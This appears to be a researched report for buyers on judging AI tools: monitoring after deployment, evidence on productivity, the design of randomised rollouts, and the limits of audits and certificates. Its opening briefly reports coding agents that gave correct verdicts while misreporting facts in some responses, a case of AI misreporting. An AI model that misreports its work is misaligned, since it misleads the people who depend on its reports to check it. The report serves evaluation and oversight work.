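A correct final verdict can also come with a false explanation. In an experiment in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), coding agents reached the right verdict all 122 times, but 16 of their responses misreported facts. A program that compared only the verdicts with an answer key would have missed these errors.

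A buyer can also compare how often an agent finishes different kinds of work. If it finishes one kind far less often than another equally difficult kind, the buyer has reason to investigate, even if no single report looks false.

### How far organisations monitor in practice

Private companies publish little about how they monitor AI after buying it. Buyers who reported a lack of capacity in the survey published by Fortune were referring to new tools. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, which found that 74% of the systems relied mainly on human evaluation. That figure doesn't show how many outputs people check or how many errors they find.

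The same source describes a test in which two systems had almost the same accuracy working alone. To make them equally reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's outputs and 29.6% of the other's. A buyer that compares only accuracy could therefore choose the system that needs more human review.

Official guidance supports monitoring but leaves many details open. For the NIST report, Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants complained that they lacked trusted standards and often didn't know what to monitor or how. The correct answers needed to check a system's output were often late, expensive or unavailable. The report organises these problems but doesn't prescribe sample sizes or alarm thresholds, so a company that wants a minimum standard would have to set its own.

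Advice for health care is somewhat more specific. In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI called for continuous quality monitoring and voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events involving AI. Federal guides on electronic health records recommend testing and monitoring with local data.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large public hospital system, had done little to detect errors or decline in its chatbots after deployment. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), staff could enter patient information into two general-purpose tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. In an internal app for sharing prompts, 79 of the 135 prompts were clinical, and most of those were for writing medical notes.

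VA had classed its separate AI scribe as high-impact, a category that requires testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. It had not classed the chatbots as high-impact, although most of the clinical prompts served a similar purpose to the scribe. VA's AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because a chatbot produces new text, such as an entry in a patient's record.

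The inspectors searched VA's patient-safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence that the chatbots caused no harm, because the system had no category for AI and VA had no way to identify records that staff had written with AI. A manager might also report what happened to a patient without knowing that a chatbot had played a part.

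VA leaders told the inspectors that they had put quick access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. Federal policy tells agencies to remove unnecessary obstacles to AI, but it also requires them to manage its risks proportionately. Labelling AI-written notes would probably have delayed access much less than a full testing programme, and would have let VA randomly sample those notes later.

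After the inspectors raised the problem, VA made plans to add an AI category to the reporting system and train staff to recognise AI-related incidents. It accepted the inspectors' three recommendations, one of them only in principle, and aims to carry them out by April 2027. The new category will still capture only incidents in which somebody suspects AI was involved.

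## Measured effects on productivity

An insurer can confirm that a tool writes accurate summaries without knowing whether the tool saves money. Vendors often answer that question with a figure for "productivity", which can mean several things. It may be reported time saved, such as an adjuster's estimate that the tool saves her an hour a day. It may be measured time on a task, such as a timed comparison in which she finishes a file in 45 minutes with the tool and 50 without it. It may be her team's output, the number of claims it settles in a week, which won't change if the finished files then wait for a manager's signature. Or it may be the firm's results, such as its total claims cost, which could get worse even as output rises if the faster settlements include more overpayments.

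A gain on one of these measures can be smaller or absent on the next, so a buyer should find out which measure a vendor's figure refers to.

### Time that staff say they saved

In late 2024, the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day over the three-month trial. Microsoft called this "a significant productivity boost when scaled across the public workforce".

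The 26-minute figure came from a survey near the end of the trial, in which 7,115 users picked a range for their average daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service used the middle of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes, which if anything lowers the average. But keen users were more likely to respond. Only 2% of respondents hadn't used Copilot, while usage data show that about a fifth of licence holders were inactive in a typical month. If a fifth of licence holders saved nothing and the rest saved as much as the users who responded, the average would be about 21 minutes.

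A bigger uncertainty is whether people know how long a task would have taken without the tool. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade, which took part in the same trial, asked its 1,000 licence holders to log every use for a week and estimate how long each task would otherwise have taken. About a third returned a log.

The evaluators then adjusted the estimates by counting the time spent on a task as a loss if the person hadn't used Copilot's output or had done the task only because Copilot was available. This turned an average saving of 1.5 hours per generated image into a loss of half an hour. The adjustment may undervalue new tasks, since some of them were probably worth doing.

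The evaluators also watched a few staff do four set tasks, six people with Copilot and five without.

| Task | Saving in the logs | Saving after adjustment | Time in the observed test, with and without Copilot | Accuracy out of 5, with and without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising research or reports | 1.6 hours | 0.8 hours | 12:37 and 41:34 | 4 and 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 0.2 hours | 0.2 hours | 7:30 and 7:43 | 4.3 and 4 |
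| Making slides | 0.8 hours | 0 hours | 10:47 and 18:30 | 1.5 and 5 |
| Analysing data | 2 hours | 0.6 hours | 25:01 and 20:33 | 1.5 and 2.7 |

The observed test had so few participants that differences in skill could explain any of its results. Still, the slide task shows why time alone is a poor measure, because Copilot users finished almost eight minutes sooner but made far less accurate slides. In data analysis, users logged large time savings, but Copilot users in the observed test were slower.

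The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 26-minute figure for Copilot, because productivity wasn't a key aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it. Some interviewees said they spent the saved time on strategic work, while others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime.

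*Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found a saving of 19 minutes a day in a six-month trial with 3,549 staff. DWP surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 people without Copilot, a comparison the wider trial lacked. But it didn't assign licences at random and had no data from before the trial, according to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*. The two groups may therefore have differed from the start, and the results still relied on what staff reported. All of these trials also used the Copilot of late 2024 and early 2025, which ran on much weaker models than those available now.

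Self-reported gains from newer tools are still hard to interpret. METR (2026), a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

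One explanation is that people take on tasks because AI has made them quicker to do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten. She worked ten times as fast, but if she would never have built it without AI, she spent an extra hour rather than saving nine. METR's staff, who know its research on how people misjudge AI's benefits, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. The survey's sample is weak because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, but that matters less when comparing the same people's answers to two questions.

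### Time measured on the task

METR's staff had in mind a randomised trial, in which chance decides which people or tasks get the AI tool. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

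The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The developers predicted reasonably well how long each task would take, but they misjudged how much the AI contributed. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explained the slowdown.

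Other causes had better evidence. The developers knew the code so well that the AI had little to add, and the projects averaged more than a million lines and had many unwritten conventions. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. A developer starting a small new project, or working on unfamiliar code, might well have been faster with the same tools.

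The developers used tools that are now outdated, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues expected that better systems could speed up this kind of work, so a buyer shouldn't cite the 19% slowdown as the effect of AI on developers in late 2026. The finding that people can misjudge even the direction of the effect seems less tied to a particular model, though it also comes from only 16 people.

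METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and newer tools, including coding agents. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both results are compatible with no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

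Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves this developer 20% of his time overall, but if he keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the trial will measure no saving. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some developers from taking part. Some participants used several agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent ran, so they found it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

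A newer design compares two AI models, so no participant has to work without AI. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours to speed up a program that gives an AI model extra training. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

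This compares one model with another, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI. The task also has a clear numerical goal, which much office work lacks. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that experiments with assigned tasks can't show whether developers get more done in their actual jobs. The result in its title suggests that a higher-scoring model doesn't guarantee that they will. An employer choosing between two models would want evidence from both assigned tasks and actual jobs.

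### What workers and teams produce

Output in customer support can be measured unusually directly, as the number of problems an employee resolves per hour. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 support staff at a software company who were given, at different times, an AI assistant that read the chat and suggested replies. Productivity rose by 14% to 15% on average and by 34% for novices, according to the summary in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026).

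The assistant was built on GPT-3, a 2020 model, so the size of the gain is out of date. The pattern of beginners gaining most may last longer, because a tool that passes on what experienced staff already know will help beginners most. The study is only loosely relevant to vendors whose AI agents answer customers on their own, since a person chose every reply. What counts as "resolved" is also open to dispute, as it is in contracts that charge per resolved query.

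Software vendors have long relied on a more impressive figure from an experiment by Peng and colleagues (2023), in which developers using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant separate from the office product, finished a task 56% faster. The blog post *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* reports that the figure still appears in sales presentations in 2026. Only 35 people completed the task, which was to write a simple web server, and the confidence interval ran from 21% to 89%. Becker and colleagues note that the model's training data probably included many similar programs.

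Cui and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot in real jobs, through randomised trials with 4,867 developers. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) identifies the employers as Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Developers with access to Copilot completed 26% more tasks, with a wide margin of error (roughly 6% to 46%), and less experienced staff gained more. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) quotes lower separate figures for two of the firms, with increases of 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture. The trials used early versions of Copilot, which mainly suggested the next few lines of code.

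These trials counted each pull request, a batch of code that a developer submits for colleagues to review, as a completed task. A developer with AI might split the same work into more batches, which would raise the count. Becker and colleagues avoided this by fixing the list of tasks before the coin flip. But their trial couldn't measure the benefit if AI led people to take on valuable work they would otherwise have skipped.

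In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared changes at firms that adopted AI tools with changes over the same period at firms that hadn't adopted them yet. Their records covered 718 firms up to March 2026 and came from Jellyfish, a company that analyses the work of engineering teams. Coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Earlier assistants, which only suggested code, had much smaller effects.

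The firms didn't finish significantly more work. Chen and Stratton counted the items that teams marked as done once the code was in use, and the whole projects they completed. For agents, their estimates rule out an increase in output of more than 12%. To check whether the items had become bigger, they used machine learning to predict how long each would take an engineer and found no change in the average.

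This method assumes that, without the agents, the adopting firms would have developed like the others. If a firm bought coding agents just as it took on a difficult project, the agents would look worse than they are. The result also covers whole firms, including staff who hardly used the tools.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared individual developers and found larger gains, but these also shrank between coding and release. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. More new apps appeared in app stores too, but downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match. A 30% increase in releases would still be valuable to a software company if its customers wanted them.

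### What reaches the firm's results

If AI made workers much more productive, some of the benefit might show up in their pay or hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) looked for such effects by linking surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, conducted in late 2023 and 2024, to official records of earnings and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their time, but the records showed no effect on earnings or hours. The estimates were precise enough to rule out changes of more than about 1%.

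These records are far more reliable than a survey of users, but they don't measure what firms produced. An insurer whose adjusters settled 3% more claims for the same pay and hours would look unchanged in the Danish data. The study covers chatbots from 2023 and 2024, before agents were widely used.

Executives report little effect too. An American working paper from February 2026, summarised in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, surveyed nearly 6,000 of them. More than 80% of firms said that AI hadn't affected their productivity over the previous three years. Respondents expected an average productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three.

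Executives' impressions are weak evidence about effects of this size. Few executives would notice a 1% gain among changes in prices, staff and demand, and those who never measured it might answer "none". Most of the three-year period also came before today's tools. The survey is still hard to reconcile with claims that AI had doubled the output of ordinary firms by early 2026, because executives would surely have noticed a doubling.

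*The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the source of the claim that 95% of generative AI pilots fail. It drew on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and some 300 publicly announced projects. It reports that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully put one into use. By those numbers, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded.

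The report also counted a tool as successful only if users or executives had reported a marked and lasting benefit, so a useful tool whose effect nobody had measured would count as a failure. General-purpose chatbots did much better in the same report. Buyers therefore have good reason to ignore the 95% figure, whether a sceptic cites it or a consultant uses it to sell services.

### Where the saved time goes

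Speeding up one step of a job has a limited effect on the whole. The consultancy Bain estimates that writing and testing code takes up 25% to 35% of software development, according to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*. If the share is 30% and AI doubles the speed of that step, the whole job takes 85% of the original time, so a team can do about 18% more (1 / 0.85). Even if writing and testing code took no time, the team could do only 43% more (1 / 0.7).

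This calculation assumes that the other steps stay the same, but AI can make them slower. Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. In June 2025, the analytics company Faros AI found a similar pattern among more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily submitted almost twice as many pull requests as before and completed 21% more tasks, but review time rose by 91%. By May 2026, its data covered 22,000 developers. The individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs and incidents had grown several times faster, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026).

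Faros sells software for tracking engineering teams, so it benefits when managers worry about such problems. Its figures don't come from a randomised trial, and heavy users of AI may differ from other teams in ways besides their AI use. But Chen and Stratton found the same bottleneck with a stronger method and a different company's data.

For claims summaries, the time adjusters spend checking reduces the time saved. If a tool cuts the reading of a file from 50 minutes to 15, but a careful adjuster then spends 25 minutes comparing the summary with the original, she saves 10 minutes. A vendor that times only the reading could honestly advertise a saving of 35 minutes.

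The bottleneck can also move to a different kind of work. If AI helps a drug company's scientists think of hypotheses twice as fast, but each experiment takes as long as before, the backlog of untested hypotheses grows. The scientists can pick better hypotheses from the longer list, but the laboratory may not produce results any faster.

Some saved time never turns into work. Ten minutes saved a day may come in pieces of two or three minutes, which are hard to use. An insurer can't settle more claims than its customers make, so if claims arrive at a steady rate, faster adjusters benefit it only if it pays less overtime, hires fewer people, settles claims sooner or gives difficult claims more attention. Employees who use the saved time for breaks may be happier and stay in their jobs longer, but a vendor's savings calculator usually values that time as if it were work.

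Firms could remove many of these obstacles by reorganising. A software company could move developers from writing code to reviewing it, or buy tools that speed up review. This takes time, so the present figures may understate AI's eventual effect. Companies bought computers in the 1970s and 1980s, but productivity statistics didn't show much gain until the mid-1990s. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* makes this comparison but leaves open whether it applies, since AI coding tools speed up one part of a process and leave the rest unchanged.

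There are some signs that software teams are adapting to AI. In 2024, DORA, an annual survey of these teams, linked greater use of AI with slightly slower delivery. In 2025 it linked greater use with faster delivery, though also with less stable software. Both results are correlations, so the change may have occurred because better-run teams adopted AI sooner in the second year.

### How much a cheap licence has to save

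A tool can be worth buying even if most of its apparent benefit never shows up in the buyer's accounts. Suppose an insurer gives 1,000 staff an AI assistant, and each saves 10 minutes a day over 220 working days. That comes to about 36,700 hours, which the vendor can call a saving of $1.8 million a year at $50 an hour.

If licences cost $30 a month each, the insurer pays $360,000 a year. It breaks even if a fifth of the saved time, about two minutes per person per day, becomes useful output. A full-time employee works 1,760 hours a year and costs $88,000 at that rate, so the insurer would recover the price of the licences if it could do the same work with about four fewer people among 1,000.

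The licence is seldom the only cost. If each employee spends 10 hours learning to use the assistant in the first year, that adds $500,000, and the insurer must put almost half of the saved time to useful work to break even (860,000 / 1,830,000 ≈ 47%). If the estimated 10-minute saving leaves out six minutes of extra checking, the real saving is four minutes, worth about $730,000 a year. Half of that time would have to go to useful work to cover the licences alone.

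Mistakes can matter more than either. A single $300,000 overpayment caused by a missing fact would equal most of the price of the licences. A tool that summarises injury claims could cause such a loss, but an assistant that helps people write emails is unlikely to.

The result also depends on the estimate of 10 minutes saved, which usually comes from a survey. If the insurer's staff overestimate their savings as much as the developers in METR's first trial did, the true saving could be negative.

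### Giving licences to randomly chosen teams first

The insurer can measure the tool's effect on its own adjusters by giving it to some teams before others. Suppose it has 60 teams. It gives licences to 30 of them, chosen at random, in January and to the other 30 in July. Until July, any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce should be due to the tool. If managers volunteer their teams instead, the comparison will mostly reflect existing differences between teams with keen managers and the rest.

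Randomly assigning whole teams is usually better than assigning individuals, because colleagues share files and advice, and an adjuster without the tool might get summaries from a colleague who has it. People who already rely on AI may object to losing it, as METR's developers did, so the insurer should make the assignments before it introduces the tool. Some staff will still use a chatbot on their own, which makes the two groups more alike and hides part of the effect, so the insurer should ask about it.

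The insurer should choose its measures before the draw. For adjusters, it could count claims settled per person each week, the average time to settlement and the share of claims reopened. It should also have experts check a random sample of settlements from both groups without knowing which group each came from. Otherwise a team could look more productive only because it had become less careful.

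The insurer should compare everyone in the 30 teams with everyone in the other 30. Comparing only active users with the rest could overstate the tool's effect, since those users may already have been faster workers. People who never open the tool should also be counted because the insurer pays for their licences.

Software teams are harder to compare. *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* (Shore, 2026) argues that development speed has no objective measure, because features, bugs and pull requests all vary in size. It also warns that delivery speed is only one component of productivity, which it defines as value produced divided by money spent. Random assignment helps somewhat, because large and small features should be spread about equally across both groups. It doesn't help if the tool changes how teams divide up or describe their work, so a company should record the planned work before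 the trial and follow it until customers are using it.

The main limit of such a trial is its size. Suppose the number of claims settled per adjuster typically varies between teams by 10% of the average (one standard deviation). With *n* teams in each group, a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction and a 20% risk of missing a real effect, the smallest effect the insurer can reliably detect is about

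2.8 × 10% × √(2/*n*).

With 30 teams in each group, the smallest detectable effect is about 7%. The insurer can detect smaller effects by comparing each team with its own record from the previous year. If that reduces the unexplained variation from 10% to 6%, the smallest detectable effect falls to just over 4%.

Ten minutes is about 2% of an eight-hour day. The insurer would need about 130 teams in each group to detect a 2% increase in output, and thousands to detect the 0.4% increase at which the licences pay for themselves. Even a well-run trial at a large company often can't show whether a cheap assistant is worth its price, so a result of "no significant effect" wouldn't mean that the company had wasted its money.

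The same trial is well suited to testing promises of large gains. If a vendor says adjusters will settle 30% more claims, 60 teams are more than enough to test that, and even 10 might do. The insurer could reasonably skip the trial for a $30 assistant that seldom causes harm, but require one before paying millions for a tool meant to replace part of its staff.

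## Existing audits and certificates and what they have shown

An insurer that can't afford to run a large test may find that the vendor already has a certificate or an audit report. Some of these documents cover how the vendor works, and others cover how well its product performs. An auditor checking how the vendor works can confirm that it reviews a sample of its summaries every month, but may not find out how many are wrong.

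| Check | What it covers | Who examines | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Safeguards for security and, if the vendor chooses, other areas | An accounting firm | The vendor |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages its AI | A certification body | The organisation |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An AI agent's safeguards and its behaviour under test | Approved auditors and testers | The vendor |
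| US medical-device clearance | Evidence of safety and effectiveness for a stated use | The Food and Drug Administration | The manufacturer, through fees, and taxpayers |
| Independent product test | Answers to a fixed set of tasks | A testing company such as Vals AI | Varies |
| New York City bias audit | How often a hiring tool favours each sex and racial group | An independent auditor | The employer |

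### Security reports

Enterprise buyers are most likely to receive a SOC 2 report. According to the University of Virginia's *SOC 2*, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants developed these reports to cover a service provider's controls, which are safeguards such as encrypting customers' files or limiting who can open them. The controls fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

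A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers whether controls were well designed on a single date. For example, METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers the security of its testing platform on 1 August 2025. A Type 2 report is better evidence because it also covers whether the controls worked over a period of time.

ContractPodAI's *Type 2 SOC 2 2024* (2025) covers contract-management software with an AI analyst called Leah, which reads contracts for key dates and obligations. The auditor examined the year to September 2024 and concluded that the company's controls for security, availability and confidentiality had worked. The security tests alone fill more than 100 pages, but none of the three categories includes whether Leah finds the right dates and obligations.

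The vendor chooses which categories the audit covers, and ContractPodAI left out processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Including it would have brought the report closer to what a legal department wants to know, but the auditor would still have tested the company's safeguards against errors rather than counted Leah's errors.

The auditor did not evaluate Microsoft Azure, which hosts the software, or the safeguards that customers have to operate themselves. In the same document, the company describes its product and promises "substantial savings in manual data entry", which a hurried reader could mistake for a measured result.

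An insurer may conclude from a report like this that the vendor took reasonable care of its customers' files that year. That conclusion matters a lot if the files contain medical records, but it depends on the auditor being honest. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes a whistleblower's claims that Delve, a startup that helps companies prepare for such audits, fabricated evidence for SOC 2 reports and security certificates and sent customers to audit firms that approved them without proper checks.

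Delve denies the allegations. It says that independent auditors are responsible for the reports and that the supposedly fabricated evidence consisted of standard templates. If the allegations are true, hundreds of companies may hold reports that don't reflect real testing. One disputed case doesn't show how common the problem is. A buyer can easily check whether the firm that signed a report is a licensed accounting firm.

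### Certificates for managing AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. To be certified, an organisation must have an AI policy, assess its AI systems' risks and effects on people, assign responsibility for the systems, and review how well these arrangements work. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so a vendor could be certified even if its tool left an injury out of one in five summaries, as long as the vendor handled the problem as its procedures required.

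A certified vendor should at least have records of how it evaluates its product, and the insurer can ask to see them. The insurer should also check that the certificate covers the product it is buying, since some certificates cover only part of a company.

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched this certificate for AI agents in 2025. It combines a review of safeguards with tests of whether the agent can be made to leak data, invent facts or take harmful actions, and it is tied to insurance against such failures.

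An insurer that pays for failures has good reason to want tests that predict them, but it also gains when more vendors get certified and buy insurance. An agent that performs well when testers deliberately provoke it could still make many ordinary errors on claim files. A buyer would therefore want to see the test results and the policy's exclusions as well as the certificate.

### Checks on the product itself

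The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI medical devices by comparing them with a device already on the market. The manufacturer supplies the evidence, often without running a new clinical trial. A hospital can conclude from clearance that the FDA has reviewed the device for a stated use, but not that the device will work equally well on the hospital's own patients. The performance of medical AI can vary between health systems, as it did with Epic's sepsis model.

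Testing companies such as Vals AI measure output quality directly. A law firm can conclude from such a test that one tool did better than another on those questions at that time, but it can infer little about a product missing from the results, because vendors could withdraw from Vals AI's study before publication.

Governments have also organised trials of outside testing. In 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with specialist testing firms. Few participants had suitable test data ready, so much of the work went into creating it. Britain has the AI Airlock for medical products, and a September 2025 government plan for the wider industry starts with professional standards for the people who check AI systems. Buyers can learn how to test from these programmes, but they can't learn the error rate of the product they are considering.

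### What New York's hiring audits measure

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to commission an outside bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify applicants about the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first such law in the world. The law regulates employers because the city has no power over software companies based elsewhere.

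The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, so the selection rates are 50% and 40%. Dividing each group's rate by the highest rate gives its impact ratio, 1 for men and 0.8 for women.

Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

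If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor counts how many in each group score above the median. This can miss a disparity that appears when an employer interviews only the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews the top ten, and eight are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

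The audit also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that chose applicants at random would tend to get excellent impact ratios but would be worthless to the employer. The audit can therefore help an employer look for one kind of discrimination, but it can't support a vendor's claim that its tool finds the best candidates.

The New York audit covers only the tool, but bias can enter at other stages of hiring. At the Barcelona employment agency that Galdón-Clavell studied, people aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the local labour force but were absent from the hiring records. The New York audit would not detect this because it doesn't cover age. The agency's gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit's result would have depended heavily on the year it was done.

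### How many employers posted an audit

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each of 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered, so the result doesn't show that 95% broke the law. Galdón-Clavell nevertheless cites the result as 5% of covered employers. A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so one employer may need an audit for software that another can use without one.

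Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails said it didn't. Others may have posted an audit where the students couldn't find it. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Some employers may also have had an audit done and kept it private. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Publishing a low ratio could help an applicant sue for discrimination, while the fine for a single continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Published audits therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

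### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits and had found 116, in 44 reports, by November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had earlier found only nine impact ratios below 0.8 among 386.

The two results can be reconciled because the first counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 each. If 2.3% of ratios are below 0.8 and these are spread at random, about half of all reports will contain at least one (1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 50%). A vendor could accurately say that 98% of its ratios were above 0.8 even if its tool had a problem with one group.

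Missing data adds to the uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, some applicants hadn't given their sex or race. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, there could have been another 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would fall to 27% (40 / 150) and their impact ratio to 0.53. If all were women whom the tool advanced, the ratio would be 1.2.

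Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, but this assumes that these applicants all belong to one group, which is unlikely. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits had little connection to the employer's own hiring. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some results. Pooling gives an auditor more data, but employers can set different passing scores for the same tool. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

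About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicants, which the law allows when there is too little real data. At least one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores tend to give every group a similar result, whatever the real tool does.

Even so, companies drew broad conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor announced whether each tool had "passed" its standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

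One problem is that the law leaves much to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules don't specify how auditors should get access to a tool, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. The required calculations are simple enough to automate, and the audit firm Eticas has done so with software described in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025). Automation makes an audit cheaper, but it can't supply missing data or show whether the data are appropriate for the employer.

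### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller examined the first two years of New York City's AI hiring law and called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The comptroller found at least 17 potential problems for the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Some concerned the quality of the audits and the independence of the auditors.

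All 32 companies had published an audit, so the review didn't cover employers that hadn't. The city had also made little use of its own technology office, which could have helped it judge the audits.

New York City relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, but applicants often don't know that a tool assessed them. Those who did complain had trouble reaching the right agency. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. They write for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

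The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better reviews and complaint handling. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate all the potential problems the comptroller had found. An employer that posts nothing may therefore face little risk unless somebody complains.

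### Where the European Union's rules stand

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a vendor can sell a high-risk system. The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The Act lists eight areas in which systems can be high-risk, including hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit.

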